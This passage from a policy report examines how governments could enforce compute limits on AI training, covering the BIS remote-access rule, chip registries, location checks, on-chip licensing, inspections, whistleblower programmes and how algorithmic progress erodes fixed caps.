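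Congress took up the narrower problem of Chinese companies renting chips they are barred from buying. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had understood that renting out computing power was not an export, so export controls didn't apply. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

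Without waiting for the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule in November meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

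BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Each chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of 750.

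The limit applies to computing speed, not total compute. A Chinese company renting 750 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 1e24 FLOP in 39 days and come close to 1e25 in a year without triggering the rule. The worked example uses 2,900 chips, nearly four times the limit.

Two features of the rule would help enforce a cap. First, BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". It may be hard to say whether two sites that exchange data twice an hour fit that description. Second, if a foreign data centre operator can't or won't say who its customers are, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. Exporters also have to keep records of the operator's own customer checks,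 including who owns the customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

But the rule doesn't require anyone to report a training run, and it doesn't affect an American start-up renting from an American cloud. It might also fail in court. BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose everything in the rule.

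A few other measures give governments part of the picture:

- Since January 2026, US licences for some chip exports to China have required the buyer to screen its own remote users, under a rule in the Federal Register.
- Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.
- The European Union makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use, as Heim and colleagues note. That is enough power for about 450 H100s, but the purpose is environmental and the reports don't identify customers.

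None of these amounts to a know-your-customer law for training.

### When several providers each see a part

A developer can avoid a reporting rule by splitting a training run across several clouds. If clouds must report any customer who uses 1e25 FLOP, and ten of them each supply a tenth of a 1e25 FLOP run, each sees only 1e24 FLOP, so all ten may be following the law without reporting anything. This is called structuring, after the practice of splitting large bank payments to stay below a reporting limit.

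The proposed remedies all involve combining what providers know. Egan and Heim want clouds to cooperate with each other and with the government. They also ask for official guidance on sharing information, since competitors may worry that exchanging facts about customers would raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues want every provider to report in the same format so the figures can be added up, and they suggest ways for companies to compare records without revealing their full customer lists. Kryś and colleagues add that the amount of data a group of chips exchanges could be a clue. However, in 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and job monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

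Providers could report a customer's rate of use as well as the total. Someone who rents 2,900 H100s for ten days uses 1e24 FLOP, but the provider could tell from the first day that they could reach 1e25 in 100 days at that rate. Reporting the rate would help when a customer moves a partly trained model from one provider to the next. It would help less when a customer splits the training across several providers at once, because each provider would see a low rate as well as a small total.

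Adding up the totals works only if the regulator knows which accounts are part of the same training run. If one company trains across several clouds, checking who ultimately owns each account should show this. In a decentralised run, the accounts belong to different people. A perfect identity check on every Covenant-72B participant would have produced a list of unrelated customers, each using a small fraction of the total. To connect them, the regulator would have needed traffic records, the customers' own declarations or the project's public announcements. Shared reporting is therefore much more promising against a single dishonest company than against a decentralised run.

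### GPU marketplaces and idle gaming computers

A GPU marketplace rents out chips that belong to many separate owners. On Vast.ai, the owners range from hobbyists to data centres and set their own prices, and customers pay by the hour with prepaid credit. Akash and io.net run similar markets on blockchains and pay owners in cryptocurrency. Prime Intellect, which organised the INTELLECT runs, also resells capacity from various cloud companies. Salad rents out idle gaming computers and pays their owners small amounts.

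Most jobs on GPU marketplaces fit on one machine or a few, such as generating images, answering questions with a trained model or adapting a small one. A customer who wants hundreds of connected chips is usually better off with a cloud company, which can put them in one building.

Identity checks vary between marketplaces. One that takes card payments has at least a billing name, while one that runs on a blockchain may know only the address of a digital wallet. Information about the job is also more scattered than at a cloud company, because the marketplace has the account and payment records while the owner of each machine can measure its power use and traffic. A reporting duty would make most sense for the marketplace, since it deals with all the owners and can add up what one customer rents from them.

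It is uncertain how much hardware these services could supply to a single customer, because a marketplace's advertised total may include machines that are switched off or already rented. Folding@home's headline figures had a similar fault. In the worked example, matching 2,900 H100s would take more than 17,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards running day and night for 100 days, since each card has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This assumes 40 per cent utilisation, which is optimistic over home connections.

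The open training runs give some idea of how much compute people have offered. The outside machines in Pluralis-8B supplied about 18 H100-equivalents at a time, less than a hundredth of the order. Covenant-72B, whose participants had data-centre servers, had about an eighth of the order. Pluralis's earlier run attracted some 1,700 consumer cards in total. If all had been RTX 4090s running at once, they would have roughly matched the 290 H100s needed for 1e24 FLOP. Marketplaces are therefore an unlikely source for a run of 1e25 FLOP but might matter under the strictest proposed cap.

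### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Even records that leave out a customer's data can be sensitive. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements from a machine could reveal something about the data it processes. Governments might also misuse what they collect. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services on request.

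The usual reply is that the checks would affect only a few very large customers, and that providers would keep most records private and report only when they had reason to suspect a violation. This argument is persuasive for a threshold of 1e26 FLOP but much weaker at 1e24, where the checks would cover many ordinary businesses and researchers.

Small providers face a similar difficulty. BIS's new rule alone is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and a data centre may struggle to answer the questions it raises. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share machines, jobs may move between sites and a middleman may hide the final user. Heim and colleagues would limit the burden by covering only providers with enough hardware for the largest runs. That would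 exempt small companies, but they are also the most likely to host one piece of a spread-out run.

There is evidence that customers move when rules tighten. As the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. In response, BIS applies its rule to data centres anywhere in the world and now requires licences for many chip sales to those four countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

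Heim and colleagues would prefer an international agreement modelled on the one that sets anti-money-laundering rules, with access to the best chips as the reward for joining. They admit that some countries might stay out to attract business, much as Ireland has attracted companies with low taxes. The reward would also lose its value if those countries could get equally good chips from outside the agreement.

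## Monitoring methods and how far they have been tested

Cloud companies' records cover only the chips they rent out. To enforce a cap, a government would also need to know what people do with chips they own, including chips sold years ago. Researchers have proposed methods ranging from an official list of chips to hardware that slows down when its permit expires. The methods available today rely mostly on paperwork and site visits, and they work best on large facilities. Several others depend on chip features that would take years to develop.

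### What the strictest proposal would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed the international ban on training above 1e24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Rahman does, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until this can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new technical body would administer it.

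| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 1e22 FLOP | No report needed |
| Training between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP | The government reports it in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training above 1e24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 1e23 FLOP | Forbidden |
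| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must declare it and keep it in a monitored building |

A report on a training run would include all the code and data. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before any declared chips moved. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move the chips to a larger monitored building and use them remotely.

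Under the draft, both large open runs of 2026 would have needed approval. A single Covenant-72B node, equivalent to about 18 H100s, would also have exceeded the cluster limit. Pluralis-8B's machines were far smaller, but the draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so spreading out a run wouldn't make it legal. The draft would also restrict research into training methods that could work outside monitored buildings, which probably includes much of the research on DiLoCo.

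Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because so few chips would take a long time to reach the cap on training compute. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, they would need about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP and two years to perform 1e24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists but many universities and businesses.

The authorities would look for the largest clusters first:

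| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for finding it | Time it would need to reach 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

On this timetable, officials would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run, or slightly before. But the timetable is for clusters working alone, and several small ones training together would need less time. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The 290 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 1e24 FLOP fall between the last two sizes, so it is uncertain whether officials would find them even if they were all in one building.

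### A registry of chips

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and records the first buyer.
2. Owners report where they have installed their chips and when they sell or move them.
3. Inspectors compare the register with what they find in the building.
4. A chip stays on the register until an inspector certifies that someone has destroyed it.

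New chips are the easiest to track. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023, so officials could start each record at the factory. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues propose combining several years of sales records with compulsory declarations, and governments could offer to buy or house chips whose owners came forward. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace, and there are probably hundreds of thousands of them in China alone.

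An almost complete registry could still be inadequate for enforcing a low cap. If it covered 99.9 per cent of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents, about 22,000 would be missing. That is enough for 75 separate runs of 1e24 FLOP, each lasting 100 days. But even if one group held all 22,000, it would have fewer than the 29,000 needed to reach 1e26 FLOP in the same time.

A chip registry could also be dangerous because it would list everyone with substantial computing power. Ansari cites a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive governments might misuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but they argue that a private company with a superintelligent AI would have far more power and much less oversight. That argument is convincing only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon.

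### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be. To check where it actually is, a server at a known place can send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

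For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip is more likely to be within 1,000 kilometres. Slow equipment on the route can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

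Locating a chip to within 1,500 kilometres is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a company in California has not ended up in China. It can't identify a building, since a circle with that radius covers about 7 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia. The method is therefore better at catching smuggled chips than at finding a banned training run on chips that never left the country. Rahman points out that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding at once. A few hundred might not alert them, because chips also break down.

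Brass and Aarne (2024), whose work Ansari summarises, estimate that the method would cost under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. They think it could be implemented in software alone on chips sold in the near future, and H100s already have a secure area that could hold the key. Rahman is less hopeful about chips already in use, because many types lack the firmware (built-in software) that the check would need.

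In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Voluntary software may help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but someone hiding chips would not install it. Scher and colleagues see the same weakness in any optional update. They suggest including location checks in important security updates, so that anyone who refuses the checks also misses the security fixes.

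The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the Commerce Department to put in place compulsory location checks for some advanced chips, to keep them from reaching unauthorised regions (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the department would study further safeguards.

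In November 2026 the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it and two other chip bills to the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said its aim was to tag any chip that leaves the United States. It would therefore be little help against a banned training run inside the country.

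### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers propose having the chip itself enforce the rules. In a scheme called offline licensing, each chip holds a digitally signed licence that expires after a set time or amount of work. The chip then drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance until the owner gets a new licence from the authority. Ansari reports that Intel already sells a similar system, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor.

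One design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, would add at most 0.5 per cent to the number of transistors on an H100. It puts 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion.

But a licence that only counts operations doesn't distinguish training from other uses. A company that runs 290 H100s all day to answer customers' questions uses as much compute as one that runs them all day to train a model. The authority would still have to check what the chips were doing before it renewed the licence.

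Licensing is also a long way from use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the controls some time between 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could adapt existing chips within one or two years, provided officials already knew where the chips were. Rahman expects the gap in coverage to last as long as today's chips remain useful.

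In a related proposal, chips could exchange data quickly only with an approved group of other chips. Ansari mentions a suggested limit of 1 gigabyte per second for traffic outside the group. Covenant-72B was trained over slower connections than that, so a limit meant to stop similar runs would have to be much lower and would interfere with a lot of ordinary work.

#### Whether the chips themselves are secure

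All these controls have to work on chips held by someone who may want to defeat them. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. The H100's security features are meant for cloud customers who share hardware, and they don't protect the chip against its owner.

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. To deter companies and criminal groups, it only has to make tampering cost more than obeying the rules. A government with its own chip laboratories could probably defeat any one chip, but doing so to thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the traces. This argument is good for large training runs but weaker for a cap that a few hundred chips could exceed.

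Other countries may object even if the technology works, because whoever issues the licences could disable the computers of a foreign company or government, and American companies design most advanced chips. Some proposals would require several governments to agree first, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

### Checking a training run afterwards

Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check a developer's account of how it used its chips, which Ansari summarises. It relies on snapshots, copies of the model's weights saved during training:

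1. At intervals, firmware on the chip calculates a hash of the current weights. This is a short code that would be different if any of the weights changed.
2. The developer keeps the full snapshots, the training data and the code.
3. An inspector collects the hashes from a sample of chips and asks the developer for the matching records.
4. The inspector loads one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next one and checks that the result agrees.

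The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer saved 1,000 snapshots from a run of 1e24 FLOP and the inspector reran ten of the intervals between them, the check would take about 1e22 FLOP, or a week on 16 H100s under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

How many chips to sample depends on how common the banned activity is. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a banned run, and the inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of including at least one of them is:

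P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 290 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre took part in a training run, an inspector who sampled 100 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the same 290 chips could be anywhere among the world's 22 million, the inspector would have to sample about 230,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip keeps a reliable log and that the inspector has access to all of them.

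Companies would be reluctant to show inspectors their weights and data, which are among their most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests running the check on a separate cluster that both sides trust. In future, a chip's secure area might let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that such systems didn't yet work across the many chips used in a large run.

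Shavit left secure and efficient versions of the procedure to future research, and Ansari still puts it at the research stage. Chips already sold would need new firmware to record the hashes, and without them an inspector can check only the runs that developers declare. A decentralised project that wanted to obey the law could probably provide the records, since Covenant-72B's team already publishes some snapshots, but a secret project would not declare its runs.

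### Recognising training while it happens

Programs can classify jobs on existing chips by their power use and network traffic. They did well in tests where customers cooperated, but Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a developer divides training among several providers.

In the buildings that Scher and colleagues want to monitor, inspectors would first establish whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other things, connecting the chips with slow cables so that they can run models but can't train them. This relies on training needing much faster links, which they say was true of the methods of 2025, but DiLoCo and its successors reduce that need. Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty, because most of its computing can consist of generating text, as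 a chatbot does.

Scher and colleagues would therefore add cameras, on-site inspectors and repeat runs of declared jobs. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips could be in many more places. If just 1 per cent of the world's stock were in clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, there would be about 2,200 such sites. This is a strong reason to move small clusters into fewer buildings, as the draft treaty requires, although the move would be expensive and disruptive for their owners.

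### Inspections, whistleblowers and financial records

Older methods of investigation need no new technology. Rahman argues that they may also work better against an operation with many sites, because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. Each additional site creates more invoices and involves more people who might talk, and evidence from one site may lead investigators to the others.

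Spreading a hidden training run over more sites exposes it more, but how much this helps enforcement depends on the size of the run. By Rahman's estimates, a hidden run of 1e26 FLOP would need thousands of small sites, but one of 1e24 FLOP could use very few. A handful of trusted people might be able to operate those sites. The added exposure therefore helps enforce a high limit but does little to enforce the strictest cap.

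#### Inspections at short notice

Under the draft treaty, a country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. Once the leading members approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year.

Rahman cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites, at 18 a year from 2011 to 2022, as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each side at most 18 a year, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They still show that rivals can accept inspections of some of their most secret facilities. But the inspectors visited sites that each country had declared, and a hidden group of chips would not be declared.

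Under the draft, every short-notice inspection also needs approval from both the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to keep using its intelligence services to check on the other. If one refused an inspection, the other would presumably be suspicious but would have no proof.

#### Paying people to report violations

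The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and protects them from retaliation. Rahman says the programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same model to illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives.

Under the bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to open a secure website for reports, and would have to start an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one. Fines from export cases would pay for the rewards. The bill doesn't cover illegal training, so Rahman recommends a parallel programme for that.

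The more people an operation involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five people and about 50 per cent with 70, the minimum number of participants in Covenant-72B. The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and people who join an illegal project out of conviction may be much less likely to report it.

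Rewards might also be small if they come out of fines, because a volunteer project may have almost no money, unlike a smuggling ring that handles $100 million. A government that wanted volunteers to come forward would probably have to pay them from public funds.

Rahman disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how useful whistleblowers are against governments. Rahman rates reward programmes as weak for this purpose because one country can't easily reach people inside another's secret projects. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries because they may know things that foreign inspectors can't find out. They would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Both views could be right, because asylum gives an insider a way out that a reward programme alone doesn't.

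#### Following the money

Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run would cost under $2 million at 1e24 FLOP, $31 million at 1e25 and $3.8 billion at 1e26. Private companies in market economies would struggle to spend billions on chips without leaving records, and money-laundering investigators have experience linking split payments. A $2 million purchase would attract much less attention.

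If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, even very large purchases may not lead to quick action. Financial records may be more useful for proving a case after a tip than for finding the case in the first place.

### How experts rate the methods

Ansari sorts 20 technical methods by how close they are to being ready for use. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no fundamental research. The last column below covers whether each method would work on chips people already own.

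| Method | Ansari's rating | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Yes |
| Classifying jobs | Usable now with cooperative operators, otherwise near-term | Yes |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Yes, if officials can find them |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Some types |
| Snapshots and partial retraining | Needs research | Only with new firmware |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Needs research | Mostly no |

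Ansari concludes that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least developed. The ratings reflect what researchers have published, and a method that is usable now, such as inspection, can still be impractical at thousands of sites.

Rahman rates countermeasures specifically against distributed training, on the assumption that governments have put them in place:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
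|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

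The memory limit would close a gap in the draft treaty, which defines a cluster only by its speed. The size of the model a site can train also depends on its memory. Rahman would require any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered. By his estimate, this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 1e25 FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would give whistleblowers and investigators more chances to discover the run.

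He rejects speed limits on internet connections because they would have to apply to everyone, including households. Traffic monitoring would be less disruptive, but most traffic is encrypted, and a training site doesn't need to send unusual amounts of data.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested the methods against a real hidden run. The registry gets the best rating only when combined with location checks, which many existing chips can't perform. Until those chips wear out, the combination would be less effective than the table suggests.

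Several imperfect methods may still work well together. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Rahman cites, propose six independent layers of verification for large-scale AI development, including chip-based methods, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. If four independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, at least one would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance, that would fall to about 34 per cent. Small training runs are probably closer to the 10 per cent case, because their size weakens nearly all the methods.

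### Countries that refuse to join

All of this assumes that a government is willing to monitor training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, argues that the agreement could work without every country because its members could control the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would also give those countries a reason to join.

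If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow them to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they think the threat is essential to the agreement. A mistaken belief about what is happening inside a foreign data centre could therefore start a war, so reliable monitoring would matter even more than for a domestic law.

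Controlling the chip supply would work best against countries that can't make advanced chips themselves. China already produces some AI chips and is investing heavily to produce more. Ansari cites research suggesting that very strict export controls can speed up such efforts. A coalition without China would therefore lose influence over time, and one without the United States would lack the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop.

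## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even a perfectly enforced cap would hold back less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. They improve the design of models, the way they train them and the data they use. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g every year, an ability that took C₀ at first takes this much after t years:

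C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, that compute falls tenfold in about 2.1 years when g is 3, 1.3 years when g is 6 and ten months when g is 16. Researchers have published all three rates.

### How fast the required compute falls

In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year.

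The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute a language model needs for a given score by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. The compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six, citing a 2024 study.

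Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a much wider set of tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score, S, for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute, F, in this way:

S = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To measure k, the team needed families of models that differed in size but shared the same training recipe. It had enough data on only three, all from Meta, with four models in each. They gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of:

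e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on those twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks the least compute used to train a model to that level between 2023 and 2025 and measures how quickly that amount fell. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Its best guess, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

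Some of those trends rest on two or three models, and the rates for individual levels run from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers are more likely to have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind. One comparison does support a high rate, 40-fold a year. A Qwen3 model trained with about a tenth of the compute beat a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, although the newer model also used more computing to answer each question.

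*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a lower rate from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. But this is the efficiency of running models, which may improve at a different speed from the efficiency of training them.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the main training run. MIRI's includes gains from later stages of training but mostly leaves out the compute those stages used. It also includes models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude from their 2025 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data, including text written by other models, may explain most of the improvement.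 Its guess is tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

For a fixed limit, the speed of catching up matters most, because it determines when someone below the limit could reproduce a known ability. A cap would probably reduce that speed, since developers catch up partly by copying stronger models, and an effective cap would leave them no new stronger models to copy. MIRI's rates are therefore a better guide to abilities that already exist when a cap begins, and the lower rates are a better guide to abilities beyond those.

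Not all developers can use the best methods immediately. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. A capability that the most efficient company could reach with 1e24 FLOP might take a much less efficient group 6e25 FLOP.

### Lowering the limit to keep up

Suppose a government bans training above 1e25 FLOP because it considers the resulting abilities dangerous. To keep those abilities out of reach, it has to lower the limit as algorithms improve. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to reach the same abilities in 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, as algorithms improve.

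| Years after the ban | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 970 | 480 | 180 |
| 2 | 320 | 80 | 11 |
| 3 | 110 | 13 | Under 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 2 | Under 1 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 1e25 FLOP has to fall to 1e24 FLOP, or 290 H100s, after 2.1 years to keep restricting the same capabilities. If they become six times as efficient each year, it has to fall that far after 1.3 years. The rent for a run that reaches those capabilities falls from about $19 million to $1.9 million over the same period, even if chips get no cheaper.

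The controls then apply to many more owners, including universities and ordinary businesses. The world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents could form at most 7,600 clusters of 2,900, or 76,000 clusters of 290. The real numbers are smaller because a few companies own most of the chips.

As algorithms improve, the hardware needed for a 100-day run would eventually fit inside a cluster that nobody has to declare, even under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which Rahman considers the strictest in the literature. That would take 4.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.9 years if it improves sixfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects controls on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One RTX 4090 could replace the original 2,900 H100s after almost nine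 years at the threefold rate, or five and a half at the sixfold rate, if its memory were large enough.

These projections may overstate how fast algorithms improve for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the benefit of the new design grew with the size of the run.

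For small runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. The 2024 study implies 22,000-fold for the same period. If progress is that much slower at small scale, each further reduction in the limit would last longer than the one before. But their largest models had under 30 million parameters, small enough to train legally under any proposed cap, so their results for larger runs are extrapolations.

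### What a count of training compute misses

A developer can also stay below a limit by using compute that the rules don't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to do this.

#### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often on text the larger one generated. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold, which could mean treating a distilled model trained with 1e24 FLOP as if it had used 1e25.

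Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write 100 billion tokens of private text for training a smaller model. Under the EU's guidelines, generating the text adds about 8e22 FLOP to the smaller model's total, at two operations per parameter for each token. The 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama doesn't count. California's SB 53 also seems to exclude Llama's training compute.

Distillation spreads existing abilities to smaller developers, but it doesn't by itself produce abilities the larger model lacked. It is therefore a bigger problem for a limit introduced after a dangerous model exists than for one introduced before.

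#### Further training of published models

Anyone can download an open model and continue training it. A group that did this with Llama would benefit from 3.8e25 FLOP of earlier training without owning the chips that performed it.

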